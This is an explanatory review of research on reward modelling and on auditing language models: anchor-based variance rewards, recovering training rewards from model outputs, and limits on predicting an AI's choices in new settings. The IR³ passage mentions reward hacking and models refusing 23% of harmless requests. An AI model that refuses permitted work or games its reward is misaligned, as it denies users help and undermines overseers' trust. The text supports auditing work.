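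Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address a different ambiguity. If people split evenly between two answers, they may all find the answers equally good, or they may disagree strongly. A Bradley-Terry model gives the answers equal scores in both cases. To separate these cases, one can give each answer a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ that represents disagreement. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

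$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding a constant to all the means changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show how good an answer is or how much people disagree about it.

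Fang and colleagues add two *anchors*, which are labels saying whether an answer is better than a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that it passes each one, and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $r = 1$ and $s = 1$. If it passes the low one 98% of the time and the high one still 50%, then $z_1 \approx 2$, so $r$ is still 1 but $s$ is only 0.5, which means people disagree less.

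Anchors replace an arbitrary convention with evidence, much as land prices did for the farmland estimates. The quality of that evidence depends on the source of the labels. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so a judge that overrates long answers could pass on that bias. The proof also covers only the kinds of prompts and answers in the data, and does not determine scores for the unusual answers that optimisation may find. Even so, the method predicted preferences and trained language models better than its competitors did on four datasets in which people often disagreed.

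### Recovering what a model was trained to do

An auditor may face the opposite task of working out, from a trained language model's answers, what reward its developers used. If training reached its optimum and the auditor knew the model's exact probabilities before and after training, the formula behind direct preference optimisation would give the reward for every answer as $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to an unknown scale $\beta$ and an unknown constant for each prompt. In practice an auditor has only a sample of answers, and many rewards fit that sample.

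In three recent studies, researchers train a language model with a known reward and then test methods for recovering that reward from the model's answers. They pair an answer from the trained model with one from the original model and treat the trained model's answer as preferred.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They collected 20,000 pairs of answers for each model. Their *failure-aware* method identifies pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores. They prove that these extra constraints shrink the feasible set. The table compares the standard methods with two versions of theirs. The middle column shows how well each reward distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text (0.5 is chance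 and 1 is perfect), and the last column shows its STARC distance from the true reward.

| Method | Separating toxic text | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels to find failures | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using only score gaps to find failures | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Both failure-aware rows use the maximum-entropy version. The reward that was best at recognising toxic text was also the furthest from the true reward, although Patel and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion. A smaller feasible set helps only if it still contains the true reward. Training makes toxic answers less likely but does not eliminate them, so in some pairs the trained model's answer is the more toxic one. The true reward scores that answer lower, but the method most strongly favours a reward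 that scores it higher. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can treat real ambiguity as error.

When the original model was trained again with the recovered rewards, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% for standard methods and 4% for the true reward. A recovered reward can evidently help reduce toxicity without being close to the true reward.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, accept this. They say that their method only has to recover a reward that explains how training changed the model, not the exact training reward. They train a neural network to score one answer from the trained model above four from the original. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model on the recovered rewards and used GPT-4 to compare the results with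 the models trained on the true rewards. The new models won between 46% and 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

The correlations are better evidence of recovery than the win rates, because any reward that fits the behaviour should reproduce it.

Beigi and colleagues next break the recovered reward into features and look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. When they trained a model to avoid these features, it refused 8% of harmless requests, down from 23%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed yet. The features may also depend on which reward the method recovers. For instance, if the trained model's answers are always both longer and more detailed, one reward that fits might be based on length and another on detail, and an auditor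 would draw different conclusions from each.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, report a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Each reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. They start with a normal prior for the weights and update it with the Bradley-Terry formula in five rounds, each using a fifth of the pairs. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the weights' covariance matrix. This value falls as the distribution narrows, and for a model with a billion parameters it was −196 with one round and −897 with all five.

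That reduction looks enormous because the distribution has many dimensions. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's representation, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16%.

The reduction still seems to have mattered in practice. When Bou and colleagues trained a language model on the mean reward after one round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive or broken text. Training on the mean reward from any later round kept the model's answers fluent and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

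An auditor can also use the distribution to judge when not to trust a score. The variance of an answer's score correlated at 0.989 with the answer's distance from the training data. Some of this correlation follows from the method, since the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from zero. The distribution also includes only rewards that the chosen features can express. If the features miss something that the true reward depends on, the distribution can narrow around a wrong reward.

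### Predicting a model's choices in new conditions

Knowing a system's objective is not always enough to predict its behaviour, because its choices also depend on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent will do outside the environment where people have observed it. The agent chooses whatever it believes will lead to the best outcome. In most of their results, the observer can see how good each outcome is for the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

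Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients already had that level. All of them would recover with treatment 1 and half of them with treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, and the AI could believe anything about them. In its view, the overall advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from

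$$0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.$$

The range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the advantage would be at least $0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35$, and the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact for changes that fix some variables at known values. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range.

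If the AI knows that something has changed but the observer does not know how the AI interprets the change, no amount of past behaviour lets the observer rule out any decision. Data on the new patients help somewhat. If the observer and the AI both know that 90% of the new patients have the blood pressure that 40% had before, the observer can conclude that the AI sees treatment 1 as worse by at most 0.55, but still cannot rule out either treatment.

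An AI's behaviour also partly reveals how much harm it believes it causes. Suppose an AI knows that 70% of patients recover with the usual treatment and 60% with a new one. It must believe that switching to the new treatment would harm between 10% and 40% of patients, who would recover only with the usual one. The minimum is the difference between the two recovery rates, and the maximum is the share of patients who don't recover with the new treatment.

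By one definition, an AI is fair if it believes that a patient would have done equally well if she had belonged to another group, such as a different sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour is always consistent with a belief that group membership makes no difference to the outcome, and also with a belief that it makes a large difference. An observer therefore cannot conclude from behaviour alone that the AI means to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

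Inferring the AI's preferences is harder if it has learned to pursue a measure of recovery that differs from the one in the data. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the AI's behaviour in the original environment puts no limits on its preferences in the new one. If at least 90% of the patients who recover according to the data also count as recovered by the AI's measure, the advantage the AI assigns to treatment 1 must lie between −0.64 and 0.82. That range is wider than before, but the observer only needs to know how the measures are related in the original environment, where it may be possible to check.
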